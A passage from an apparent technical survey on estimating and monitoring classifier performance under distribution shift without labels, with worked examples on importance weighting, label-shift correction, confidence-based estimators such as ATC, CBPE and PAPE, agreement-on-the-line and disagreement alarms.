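Σ q(x) r(x) = Σ p(x) (q(x)/p(x)) r(x) = E_p[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)], with w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

The subscript p means the expectation is over the reference distribution. For continuous inputs, p and q are densities and integrals replace the sums.

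In the two-group example, group A's share falls from 80% to 50%, so its weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Group B's share rises from 20% to 50%, so its weight is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error is 0.8 × 0.625 × 10% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 30% = 20%, which equals the current risk.

In practice, operators usually divide by the sum of the weights, which means they need to know the weights only up to a constant factor:

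R̂_w = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because some cases count for much more than others. The usual measure of this cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

With 8,000 cases at a weight of 0.625 and 2,000 at 2.5, the effective sample size is 10,000²/15,625 = 6,400. The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to how much the losses vary. Here, losses vary more in the heavily weighted group B, so the formula slightly overstates the effective sample size. It implies a standard error of 0.50 percentage points, but the correct value is about 0.55.

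### Estimating the weights

Real inputs rarely fall into two groups that an operator can count. A common solution is to train a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell new inputs from old ones. This requires no outcomes. If α is the share of new cases in the pooled data and π(x) is the probability that a case with input x is new, Bayes' rule gives

w(x) = ((1 − α)/α) × π(x)/(1 − π(x))

If the example has 10,000 old and 10,000 new cases, group A contains 8,000 old cases and 5,000 new ones, so its π is 5/13 and the formula gives 0.625.

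The classifier has to give accurate probabilities as well as rank cases correctly. With equal numbers of old and new cases, a π of 0.98 gives a weight of 49 and a π of 0.99 gives 99, so an error of one percentage point can double a weight. The operator should also compute the weights on cases outside the domain classifier's training set, since a flexible classifier can memorise which of its training cases were old.

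Direct density-ratio fitting avoids the classifier. Least-squares importance fitting looks for the function w that minimises

½ E_p[w(X)²] − E_q[w(X)]

An analyst can estimate both terms by averaging over old and new inputs. Apart from a constant, the expression equals half the mean squared difference between w and the true ratio. For group A, the expression is 0.4w² − 0.5w, which is smallest at w = 0.625. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) caps the fitted weights at B and proves an error bound that depends on B and on the flexibility of the functions being fitted.

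### What clipping trades away

Clipping replaces every weight above a ceiling with the ceiling. This reduces noise but biases the estimate towards the old conditions. In the two-group example, a ceiling of 2 lowers the expected estimate from 20% to 18.9%. With 100 reference cases, clipping reduces the root mean squared error from 5.5 to 5.2 points. With 10,000 cases, it increases the error from 0.55 to 1.2 points.

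*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) reports the same pattern for weights used in prediction intervals. If the shift stays fixed while the data grow, any ceiling that adds bias eventually does worse than one that adds none. Clipping adds little bias when the old and new distributions are close. In the paper's running example, a small subgroup has a weight of 21 and its share of the population grows by one percentage point. A ceiling of 1 cuts the largest relative weight to 1.01 and adds one percentage point of bias. A ceiling of 5 removes less of the noise and still adds 0.8 points of bias.

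Clipping may also have no effect. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tested it on estimates that reweight records of past decisions about who receives a limited resource. The median change from clipping was zero at every ceiling, even when the largest weights reached 50. The problem came from many moderately large weights, while a ceiling affects only the largest ones. The paper limits this conclusion to settings like its own, where the design keeps the weights bounded.

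### Where the weights fail

Reweighting cannot supply losses for inputs that are missing from the reference data. Suppose a new group C makes up 10% of current cases, with A and B at 45% each. Groups A and B contribute 18 points to the total error, so the current risk is anywhere from 18% to 28%, depending on the error rate in C. The weighted estimate R̂_w is 20%, because dividing by the sum of the weights amounts to assuming that group C has the same average error as the rest. The missing group can be detected before this division, because the weights should average 1 over the reference data but here average 0.9. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that guarantees for models trained with importance weights typically become vacuous when the reference data fail to cover the new inputs.

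Even with full coverage, small shifts in many features can give a few cases enormous weights and greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose the inputs are d independent, normally distributed features and the mean of each one moves by half a standard deviation. The effective sample size is then about n × e^(−d/4), where n is the number of test cases. For 10,000 cases, that is about 7,800 with one feature, 820 with ten and 6 with thirty.

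If a normally distributed feature keeps its mean but its variance doubles, E_p[w²] is infinite. The operator's computed effective sample size may still look adequate because the sample doesn't yet include a case with a huge weight.

Wrongly estimated weights are harder to notice. Suppose the domain classifier's inputs don't include the group or any feature that predicts it. Every weight is then 1, the estimate stays at 14%, and the effective sample size is 10,000, which gives no sign of a problem. Adding reference cases would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

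Finally, the weights depend only on inputs, so they don't correct for concept shift. When the error on group B rises to 45%, the estimate stays at 20% instead of rising to 27.5%.

### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the weights depend on the outcome: w(y) = q(y)/p(y). The operator knows the outcomes of the reference cases but has to infer the new outcome frequencies from unlabelled data. This is possible because label shift leaves the inputs within each outcome class unchanged. A fixed classifier therefore keeps its sensitivity, the share of positive cases it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of negative cases it flags. It follows that

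predicted-positive rate = sensitivity × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

and so

prevalence = (predicted-positive rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Suppose a diagnostic model has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, and now flags 31% of patients. The prevalence is (0.31 − 0.1)/(0.8 − 0.1) = 0.30. If prevalence was 0.10 in the reference data, sick patients get a weight of 3 and healthy ones get 0.78. Reweighting raises the model's estimated error from 11% to 13%.

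With more than two classes, the same calculation uses a confusion matrix C, whose entry in row k and column l is the share of class-l cases that the model assigns to class k. If μ lists how often the model predicts each class on new data, the new class frequencies are C⁻¹μ. C must be invertible, and every class in the new data must appear in the reference data.

The inversion is unstable when the classifier barely separates the classes. With 1,000 unlabelled patients, the predicted-positive rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, which becomes 2.1 points for the prevalence after dividing by 0.7. If the sensitivity were 0.55 and the false-positive rate 0.50, the divisor would be 0.05 and the standard error about 32 points. With many classes, the same problem can occur if the model often confuses two of them. Errors in C also add uncertainty. If the sensitivity is estimated from only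 50 sick patients, that alone adds about 2.4 points in the first example.

The method also fails if symptoms change. Suppose the prevalence stays at 10% but a pollen season raises the false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.2. The model now flags 26% of patients, and the formula estimates a prevalence of 23%. An impossible estimate, such as a negative prevalence, can expose a violation of the label shift assumption, but a plausible estimate does not confirm that the assumption holds.

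### Making label-shift estimates efficient

Confusion-matrix inversion uses only the predicted class and discards everything else in the input. Lee, Ma and Zhao (2025), in *Efficient Inference Under Label Shift in Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, developed an estimator that uses the inputs fully and also works for continuous outcomes. It is efficient, meaning that in large samples it has the smallest variance of any well-behaved estimator. It targets the new average of any chosen function s of the input and outcome. If s is the loss, that average is the current risk:

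θ̂ = (1/m) Σ b(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ρ(yᵢ) (sᵢ − b(xᵢ))

The left-hand sum runs over m new unlabelled cases and the right-hand sum over n reference cases. Here ρ(y) estimates q(y)/p(y). The function b uses only the input, but within each outcome class its average equals the average of s. Label shift preserves those class averages, so the average of b over the new inputs estimates the current risk. The right-hand sum has expected value zero for any ρ, so a poor ρ makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

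For the diagnostic model, if b's only input is the model's prediction, b is 22.9% for a flagged patient and 8.6% for any other. It then averages 20% among sick patients and 10% among healthy ones, which are the model's error rates for those groups. When 31% of patients are flagged, b averages 13% overall, the same answer as before. With a richer input, b can vary less from sample to sample.

Lee and colleagues start with a guess at ρ, use it to estimate the new outcome frequencies, compute a better ρ from those, and repeat the procedure with it. The initial guess need not be correct, but the efficiency result requires a model of the outcome given the input that converges quickly enough on the reference data. New outcomes must also lie within the range of the old ones.

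In a simulation with 500 cases, about half of them labelled, the method's mean squared error in estimating the average outcome under the new conditions was about 7% higher than with the true ρ. The same researchers' earlier method had an error 37% higher. The new method was also used to estimate the number of plankton in 329,832 images from 2014, using 421,238 labelled images from 2013. Its 95% interval was 433 wide, compared with 578 for weights from an inverted confusion matrix and 8,466 for prediction-powered inference, an earlier way of combining predictions with labels. All the estimates were close to 39,150, so the gain was in precision. The narrow interval is trustworthy only if images of each kind looked the same in both years.

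### Splitting a performance drop into its causes

An operator with some labels from the new conditions can work out how much of a drop came from changed inputs and how much from changed outcomes given the inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, do this with a shared distribution S that favours inputs common in both the old and new data. Its density is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). Let r_P(x) and r_Q(x) be the expected loss at input x under the old and new conditions. The rise in risk is then

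(E_S[r_P] − E_P[r_P]) + E_S[r_Q − r_P] + (E_Q[r_Q] − E_S[r_Q])

In the two-group example, S consists of 68% group A and 32% group B. The total error rises from 14% to 27.5% as follows:

| Change | What it measures | Rise in error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Old inputs to shared inputs, old outcomes | More of the hard but familiar cases | 2.3 |
| Old outcomes to new outcomes, shared inputs | Concept shift | 4.8 |
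| Shared inputs to new inputs, new outcomes | Poor results on inputs that used to be rare or absent | 6.4 |

To estimate these terms, the analyst reweights both datasets to match S. The weights on the old data are proportional to q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which never exceeds 1, so this method avoids the extremely large weights that q(x)/p(x) can produce.

The split isn't unique, though. Here changed inputs account for 8.7 points and concept shift for 4.8. If we change the mix first and the outcomes second, as in the original example, the figures are 6 and 7.5. They differ because the concept shift affects only group B, which makes up 32% of the shared distribution but 50% of the new data. Cai and colleagues found that the choice of shared distribution had little effect on their qualitative conclusions, but the example shows that it can change the amounts.

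Their experiments show how splitting the accuracy drop by cause can guide a repair. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia, without information on education, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to differences in employment between people with the same inputs. Adding education as an input raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, and the drop came mainly from the change in inputs. Reweighting the training data raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%.

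In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues applied the same method to US census and traffic data. They examined 169 pairs of source and target populations, mostly from different places, in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. Changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes accounted for over half the drop in 87.2% of the pairs, although the paper's introduction gives the figure as 80%. Changes in the inputs dominated only in a comparison over time, between 2010 and 2017. They suggest that tables often omit features that affect the outcome, such as local economic conditions, whereas an image or a text usually contains most of what determines its label.

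In an August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the work to eight datasets and 172 pairs. They again found that the most common kind of shift was a change in P(Y|X), the distribution of outcomes given the inputs. Importance weighting would have missed much of the resulting loss in performance, so an operator who uses it on tabular data should have a specific reason to believe that P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

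### Population change and data faults together

A fault in the software that prepares a model's inputs can look like a change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the software fails to match some users to their listening records, it sets their activity to zero. Importance weighting then gives more weight to users in the old test data who really were inactive, and who were more likely to leave.

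When Leest and colleagues simulated a real fall in user activity, importance weighting estimated the model's F1 score to within 1 point on average, while assuming no change was off by 12 points. When they instead simulated a recording fault by setting the activity of a random half of users to zero, weighting was off by 16 points and assuming no change by 9. Optimal transport, which matches new inputs to old labelled cases and uses their labels, was off by an average of 5 points for the fault and 41 for the real fall.

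Their own method reproduces both kinds of change on the labelled reference data:

1. Use the system's logs to find which faults have occurred and how often.
2. Recreate them in the reference data. If age has gone missing from 60% of new records, delete it from the same share of old ones and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Weight the reference cases to match the new population, using only data that the faults did not affect.
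4. Run the model on the altered cases and score it against the known outcomes, using the weights.

To estimate the benefit of repairing one fault, the operator repeats the test without that fault and compares the two scores. The method requires logs that describe the faults correctly and reference data that cover the new population. Among cases with the same values of the weighting variables, the other features and outcomes must also have the same distribution as in the old test data.

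Leest and colleagues added simulated faults to twelve public tabular datasets and three sets of dated records. They estimated the weights with a logistic regression and clipped them at 5. The table shows the average error, in points, in the estimated F1 score for some of the tests.

| Data and fault | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve datasets, missing values | 4.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
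| Twelve datasets, changed definitions | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| Music subscribers, missing values | 11.2 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Music subscribers, outdated activity data | 11.4 | 17.0 | 8.5 |
| Loan defaults, missing values | 2.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 |

The combined method was usually the most accurate, but not for the F1 score on loan defaults. Errors of seven or eight points for the music service would be too large for an operator who can tolerate only five. When four faults occurred at once, accuracy improved as the method accounted for more of them.

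Population weighting made estimates of a repair's benefit more accurate in every reported combination of dataset, fault and metric. In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, a failed join affected many users in week 6, but fixing it would have helped little. In week 9, correcting a mix-up in currency units would have produced by far the largest gain. The combined method identified this gain, while the same test without population weighting predicted a slight loss.

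All these faults were artificial, and the main experiments assumed that the operator had identified them correctly. The simulation also included a failure unrelated to them. In week 8, the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the drop. The operator would have had to wait 37 days to learn of the drop from labels, because outcomes in this example take that long to arrive.

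## Estimating accuracy without labels

Importance weighting estimates the current risk from a model's losses on old cases. Other methods use signals from new cases, such as the model's confidence or how often other models give the same answer, which an operator can observe as soon as the predictions exist. Most of these methods estimate current accuracy, which is 1 minus the current risk when risk is measured as the error rate.

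### Average confidence

Most classifiers attach a confidence between 0 and 1 to each prediction. Confidences are calibrated if, among all predictions with confidence s, a fraction s is correct. If they are calibrated on the new data, their average equals the expected accuracy. For three predictions with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the expected number of correct answers is 2.3, so the expected accuracy is about 0.77.

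Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that under this condition the average confidence is an unbiased and consistent estimate of the current accuracy. They also give an interval. If predictions are right or wrong independently of one another, the number of correct ones follows a Poisson binomial distribution, which is like the binomial except that each case has its own probability. Its mean and variance are

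mean = Σ sᵢ and variance = Σ sᵢ(1 − sᵢ)

where sᵢ is the confidence of prediction i. In the example, the chance of three correct answers is 43%, of two 44%, of one 12% and of none 1%. With 300 predictions, 100 at each of the three confidences, the expected number correct is 230 and the standard deviation is 7. The 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 72% to 81%.

This interval is for the accuracy the operator would measure if labels for those 300 cases arrived. The underlying current accuracy is easier to estimate. The average confidence estimates it with a standard error of 0.7 points, compared with 2.4 points for the accuracy measured on 300 labelled cases. Perfectly calibrated confidences would therefore be more useful than the labels for this estimate, because each label adds the chance variation of a single case.

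The interval does not account for errors in the confidences, as Kivimäki and colleagues acknowledge, or for mistakes in the labels used to calibrate them. If every confidence is five points too high, the estimate is also five points too high, but the interval is no wider. With 30,000 predictions, it would extend only half a point on either side of the wrong estimate.

### How a shift breaks calibration

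A developer can check a model's confidences against the reference data and fit a mapping that corrects them, but this doesn't guarantee calibration on new data, even under pure covariate shift. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases in group A and 30% in group B, and the mix of A and B moves from 80/20 in the reference data to 50/50 in the new data. The model's accuracy falls from 86% to 80%. If it reports a confidence of 0.9 in group A and 0.7 in group B, its average confidence falls by the same amount. If it reports 0.86 for every case, it is perfectly calibrated on the reference data, but its average confidence stays at 86% on the new data.

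Kivimäki and colleagues tested how well average confidence estimates accuracy under covariate shift, which they simulated by increasing the share of hard cases. They used seven types of classifier and batches of 500. When the best boundary between the classes was a straight line, average confidence after calibration differed from accuracy by a mean of 1.3 points. When the boundary was curved, a logistic regression, which can produce only straight boundaries, had a calibration error of 0.1% before the shift, but under the largest shift its average confidence was off by 27 points as its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, barely better than guessing.

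Across models and shifts, the correlation between this estimate's error and the calibration error was 0.98 with the straight boundary and 0.99 with the curved one. How well the method works therefore depends largely on how well the model stays calibrated under the shift, which an operator can't measure without labels for the new data.

### Thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence, or ATC, doesn't treat confidences as probabilities. Garg and colleagues proposed it in the same 2022 paper that proved the need for an assumption about the shift. It takes three steps:

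1. Measure the error rate on the reference data.
2. Find the threshold at which the share of reference cases with lower confidence equals that error rate.
3. Estimate the accuracy on new data as the share of cases with confidence above the threshold.

The method assumes only that the share of cases below the threshold continues to match the error rate, not that those cases are the ones the model gets wrong. The assumption can hold for a badly calibrated model and fail for a perfectly calibrated one.

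For example, suppose the confidences in group A are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.0, those in group B are spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, and all of them are calibrated. On the reference data, 14% of cases have a confidence below 0.78, which matches the error rate, so ATC sets the threshold at 0.78. After the mix moves to 50/50, 35% of cases fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates the accuracy at 65%, but the true accuracy is 80%. ATC counts every case below the threshold as an error, although the model gets 64% of them right. On the reference data, an equal number of errors above the threshold offset these correct cases, but after the shift there are too few errors above it to do so.

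Kivimäki and colleagues found the same bias in simulated data with calibrated confidences, where ATC underestimated accuracy more as the shift grew. In their test with a straight boundary, the largest shift lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 3 points. ATC's estimate was off by more than 6 points, so assuming no change in accuracy would have given a smaller error.

### Recalibrating for the new data

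Accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) extends average confidence to other metrics with a method called confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). CBPE uses the calibrated probability of the positive outcome to estimate how many cases fall into each cell of the confusion matrix. If the model flags a patient with a 0.9 probability of disease, CBPE adds 0.9 to the true positives and 0.1 to the false positives. If the model doesn't flag a patient with a 0.4 probability, CBPE adds 0.4 to the false negatives and 0.6 to the true negatives.

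Suppose four patients have probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, and the model flags the first two. The expected counts are 1.6 true positives, 0.4 false positives, 0.5 false negatives and 1.5 true negatives. The estimated accuracy is 78%, the precision 80% and the F1 score about 0.78.

CBPE calibrates on the reference data, so it fails when a shift breaks that calibration. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, add importance weights to solve this problem. Their method, probabilistic adaptive performance estimation or PAPE, works as follows:

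1. Use a domain classifier to give each reference case an importance weight wᵢ.
2. Fit a mapping c from the model's scores to outcomes on the reference data, using those weights.
3. Apply the mapping to the scores on the new data.
4. Use the recalibrated probabilities in CBPE.

If the scores take only a few distinct values, the mapping is a weighted average over the reference cases with score s:

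c(s) = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here yᵢ is 1 for a positive outcome and 0 for a negative one. The mapping affects only the performance estimate, not the model's predictions. For the model that outputs 0.86 for everyone, the same weighted average of correct and incorrect predictions gives 80%, which is the model's true accuracy after the mix changes.

Białek and colleagues prove that for metrics that average a score between 0 and 1 over cases, the error in the estimate is at most the calibration error that remains on the new data after recalibration. If the recalibrated probabilities are off by an average of 3 percentage points, the accuracy estimate is off by at most 3 points. This bound ignores sampling noise, and the operator can't compute it without labels.

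Like importance weighting, PAPE assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same and that the reference data cover the new inputs. It can be less noisy than importance weighting because it averages probabilities rather than zeros and ones. Białek and colleagues prove this for the case of no shift, but they treat the calibration as exact, whereas in practice PAPE has to learn it from the same labelled cases.

The assumption of covariate shift matters in the clinic example, where the share of coughing patients rises from 26% to 38%. With correct weights and calibration, CBPE and PAPE would both estimate a 28% error for the model that calls every coughing patient sick. That estimate is correct if a nurse is referring more patients because they cough, but eight percentage points too high if an outbreak caused the rise.

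### The evaluation of PAPE

Białek and colleagues presented PAPE at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Three of the four authors work for NannyML, which develops monitoring software and includes CBPE in its library. Two of them also co-wrote both papers by Kivimäki and colleagues.

The evaluation used US census data from all 50 states for five tasks, such as predicting income or employment. Five standard types of model were trained on data from 2015. The 2016 data served as reference data, and the data from 2017 and 2018 were divided into batches of 2,000 cases. Excluding small datasets and models that did worse than guessing left 959 combinations of dataset and model, with 36,557 batches.

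The table shows the average absolute difference between estimated and measured performance, in units of the standard error of a measurement on 2,000 cases. Even an estimate equal to the model's true accuracy would score about 0.8, because measured accuracy varies by chance. The difference-of-confidences method uses resampled reference data to estimate how changes in average confidence relate to changes in performance.

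| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| CBPE | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

PAPE had the lowest error on all three metrics. For accuracy and F1, importance weighting alone gave about 90% of PAPE's improvement over assuming no change. PAPE's advantage over CBPE was larger when measured by root mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight. For accuracy, this error was 1.28 for PAPE, 1.40 for importance weighting and 1.75 for CBPE. Two other methods, one based on optimal transport and one that trains a second model on the monitored model's predictions, estimated accuracy less well than assuming no change.

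ATC and the difference-of-confidences method were designed to estimate accuracy, so their poor results on AUC and F1 are not surprising. The 959 combinations are far from independent trials, because five models made predictions about the same people.

PAPE was most useful when performance changed a lot. When performance stayed within two standard errors of the reference value, assuming no change was accurate enough. In an earlier version of the paper, Białek and colleagues tested the effect of batch size on one dataset. All the methods became less accurate with smaller batches, and importance weighting lost the most accuracy.

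The census data have relatively few features and include a large amount of labelled reference data. Białek and colleagues expect PAPE to work best with low-dimensional data, because the weights become harder to estimate as the number of features grows. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how well PAPE works on images or text.

### Accuracy on a line

For image classifiers, researchers have found a pattern across models that doesn't require confidences at all. If they plot many models' accuracy on reference data against their accuracy on a shifted dataset, the points often lie close to a straight line. This pattern is known as accuracy-on-the-line. It is clearest on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7%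 becomes about 2. The line is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(reference accuracy) + b

where a is the slope and b the intercept. Suppose a = 0.9, b = −0.5 and a model's reference accuracy is 95%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 1.645 − 0.5 = 0.98, and the new accuracy is Φ(0.98), or about 84%. A model with 80% reference accuracy would fall to about 60%, so on this line the weaker model loses 20 points and the stronger one 11.

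The difficulty is that finding the line this way requires labels from the shifted dataset. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way round this for neural networks. The agreement between two models is the share of cases on which they make the same prediction. Measuring it requires no labels, since the analyst only compares one model's outputs with the other's. When accuracies fell on a line, agreement between pairs of models also fell on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The simplest version of their method has four steps:

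1. Measure each model's accuracy on the labelled reference data.
2. Measure the agreement of every pair of models on the reference inputs and on the new inputs.
3. Convert the agreements to the probit scale and fit a line to them, which gives a and b.
4. Put each model's reference accuracy into the equation above.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses the agreement of each particular pair. For models h and h′,

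½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_new(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_new(h′))] = Φ⁻¹(Agr_new) + a × {½[Φ⁻¹(Acc_ref(h)) + Φ⁻¹(Acc_ref(h′))] − Φ⁻¹(Agr_ref)}

where Acc is accuracy and Agr is the agreement of the pair. Only the two accuracies on the left are unknown. With at least three models, the equations for all the pairs determine every new accuracy, and the analyst solves them by least squares.

An operator who has only one model can use saved versions from different stages of its training in place of separately trained models. When Baek and colleagues did this, their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, a set of everyday photographs collected to reproduce an older test set. With separately trained models, the average error was 1.1 points.

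The table shows the average error in points for some of the datasets. R² measures how closely the agreements fit a line, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| New data | R² of agreement line | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2 photographs | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| fMoW-WILDS satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
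| Camelyon17-WILDS tissue images | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |
| iWildCam-WILDS wildlife images | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |

A nearly perfect fit doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. On CIFAR-10.2, the accuracy line had a slope of 0.768 and an intercept of −0.287, while the agreement line had a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. For a model with 95% reference accuracy, the accuracy line gives a CIFAR-10.2 accuracy of 83.6%, and the agreement line gives 87.6%. This four-point difference is about the size of the method's average error.

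### Where the line fails

On the tissue and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely, and ALine-D was off by about five points. Baek and colleagues recommend checking how well the agreement line fits before trusting the estimates. That check would have flagged the problem in both cases. They also found that the slopes and intercepts of the agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. For other models, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, agreement could follow a different line from accuracy.

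No theorem guarantees that the lines match, so the method relies on an empirical regularity, which a spurious correlation can break. Suppose most photographs of cows in the reference data show grass, and all the models have learned to look for grass. If the new photographs show cows on beaches and other animals on grass, the models will make the same mistakes. Their agreement may stay as high as before while their accuracy falls sharply, and the check on the agreement line would not detect the drop.

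The benchmarks may favour the method. Salaudeen and co-authors argued in 2025 that benchmarks on which accuracies follow the line may be misspecified as tests of robustness to spurious correlations. Suppose one model relies on grass and another doesn't. The first might have 95% accuracy on the reference data and 60% on the new photographs, and the second 90% and 88%. The model that is more accurate on the reference data is less accurate on the new photographs, so a line through the two points slopes downwards. A strong upward line therefore suggests that the benchmark contains no shift of this kind. If so, good results on these benchmarks show that the method works for shifts that affect all models similarly, but they don't show that it works when a spurious correlation breaks. Baek and colleagues themselves cite studies that found curved or downward relationships.

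### Alarms based on disagreement

Sometimes an operator only needs to know whether a model has deteriorated. Disagreement can help because models that fit the reference data equally well must give similar answers where those data are plentiful, but can differ elsewhere. A basic disagreement monitor works like this:

1. Train several models that all do well on the reference data.
2. Measure how often they disagree on each of many held-out reference batches.
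3. Set a threshold that few of those batches exceed.
4. Raise an alarm if disagreement on a new batch exceeds the threshold.

If an alarm is triggered when a new batch's disagreement rate exceeds the fifth-highest rate among 99 reference batches, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, provided all 100 batches are exchangeable. This guarantee assumes no shift at all, so it doesn't cover benign shifts, which may also make the models disagree more.

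In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) address benign shifts, which do not reduce performance, with D3M, an algorithm that also monitors disagreement between models. They report low false-positive rates under these shifts. For shifts that do reduce performance, they derive bounds on how many cases D3M needs to detect the problem with high probability. They tested D3M on standard benchmarks and a large internal medicine dataset, and conclude that it is a viable alert mechanism for high-stakes uses.

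A monitor using only unlabelled data can't guarantee both few false alarms and reliable detection for every possible shift. In the clinic example, the benign outbreak and the harmful referrals produce the same unlabelled records, so a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate during the outbreak will also detect the harmful change only 5% of the time. Guaranteeing both therefore requires an assumption that rules out one of these situations.

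Under any shift, two models' error rates add up to at least the rate at which they disagree, because at most one of them is right when they disagree about a case. If they disagree on 30% of new cases, at least one has an error rate of 15% or more. Agreement doesn't show that either model is accurate, because two models can agree on every case and be wrong about all of them.

Agreement is more informative if the operator knows the second model's accuracy on the new data. The first model's accuracy then differs from the agreement rate by at most the second model's error rate. For example, if the second model is 95% accurate and the two agree on 88% of cases, the first model's accuracy is between 83% and 93%. A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, might serve as the second model because it may cope better with new conditions. But the operator needs labels to confirm its accuracy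 on the new data, or has to assume that the shift has not lowered it.

### Comparing the methods

How these methods rank depends on the data. ATC was much more accurate than average confidence on most of Baek and colleagues' image datasets. On the census data, ATC was hardly better than assuming no change, while CBPE, which gives the same accuracy estimate as calibrated average confidence, had a much lower error. The studies also used different models and measures of error, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. ODP-Bench, a 2025 benchmark, aims to make comparisons fairer by using a common set of trained models and datasets to test methods that predict performance under shift.

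Past data allows a more relevant comparison. If labels for last year's inputs have since arrived, an operator can run each method on those inputs and check whether its estimates were closer to the measured accuracy than the assumption that accuracy had not changed. This shows how the methods handled last year's shifts, but the best of them could still fail on a new kind of shift.

### Concept shift with unchanged inputs

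None of these methods detects a rise in error when the inputs stay the same. In the two-group example, the mix first moves to 50/50, and later the error on group B rises from 30% to 45% with no change in the inputs. The table shows the expected estimates if the weights are exact and the confidences are calibrated on the reference data. Except in the second row of estimates, the confidences vary within each group as in the ATC example.

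| Measure | Reference data | After the mix changes | After outcomes in group B also change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 86% | 80% | 72.5% |
| Average confidence | 86% | 80% | 80% |
| Average confidence, 0.86 for everyone | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| ATC | 86% | 65% | 65% |
| Importance weighting | 86% | 80% | 80% |
| PAPE | 86% | 80% | 80% |

None of the estimates changes in the last column, because confidences, importance weights and agreements between fixed models depend only on the inputs. Disagreement monitors fail for the same reason. With ALine, concept shift alone would not change the agreement between any pair of models, apart from sampling noise. The fitted line would have slope 1, intercept 0 and an almost perfect fit, so an estimate of no change would pass the recommended check.

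Leest and colleagues note that performance estimation methods commonly assume that P(Y|X) stays the same. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), a paper on image classifiers, describes its setting as covariate shift but specifies only that the set of possible labels stays the same. This condition is much weaker. Swapping the labels "cat" and "dog" would satisfy it, even though P(Y|X) would change.

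## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and changed input distributions

Estimating accuracy without labels requires strong assumptions about the shift, so many operators settle for a warning that the inputs have changed. One approach is to flag a single input that looks unlike the reference data, such as a photograph of an airplane sent to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. Another is to detect that a whole batch comes from a different distribution.

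A method that detects unfamiliar inputs may fail to detect a changed input distribution, and vice versa. When the mix of groups A and B moves from 80/20 to 50/50, the distribution has changed, but every case is familiar. One airplane among 10,000 cats and dogs is unfamiliar, but it hardly changes the distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* points out that the methods for flagging unusual medical images were not designed to monitor change over time.

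### Scoring a single input

Most OOD scores come from the classifier that is already in use. For each class k, a neural network computes a number zₖ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The table gives three common scores, written so that a higher value means a less familiar input.

| Score | Formula | High when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1 − max pₖ | No class gets a high probability |
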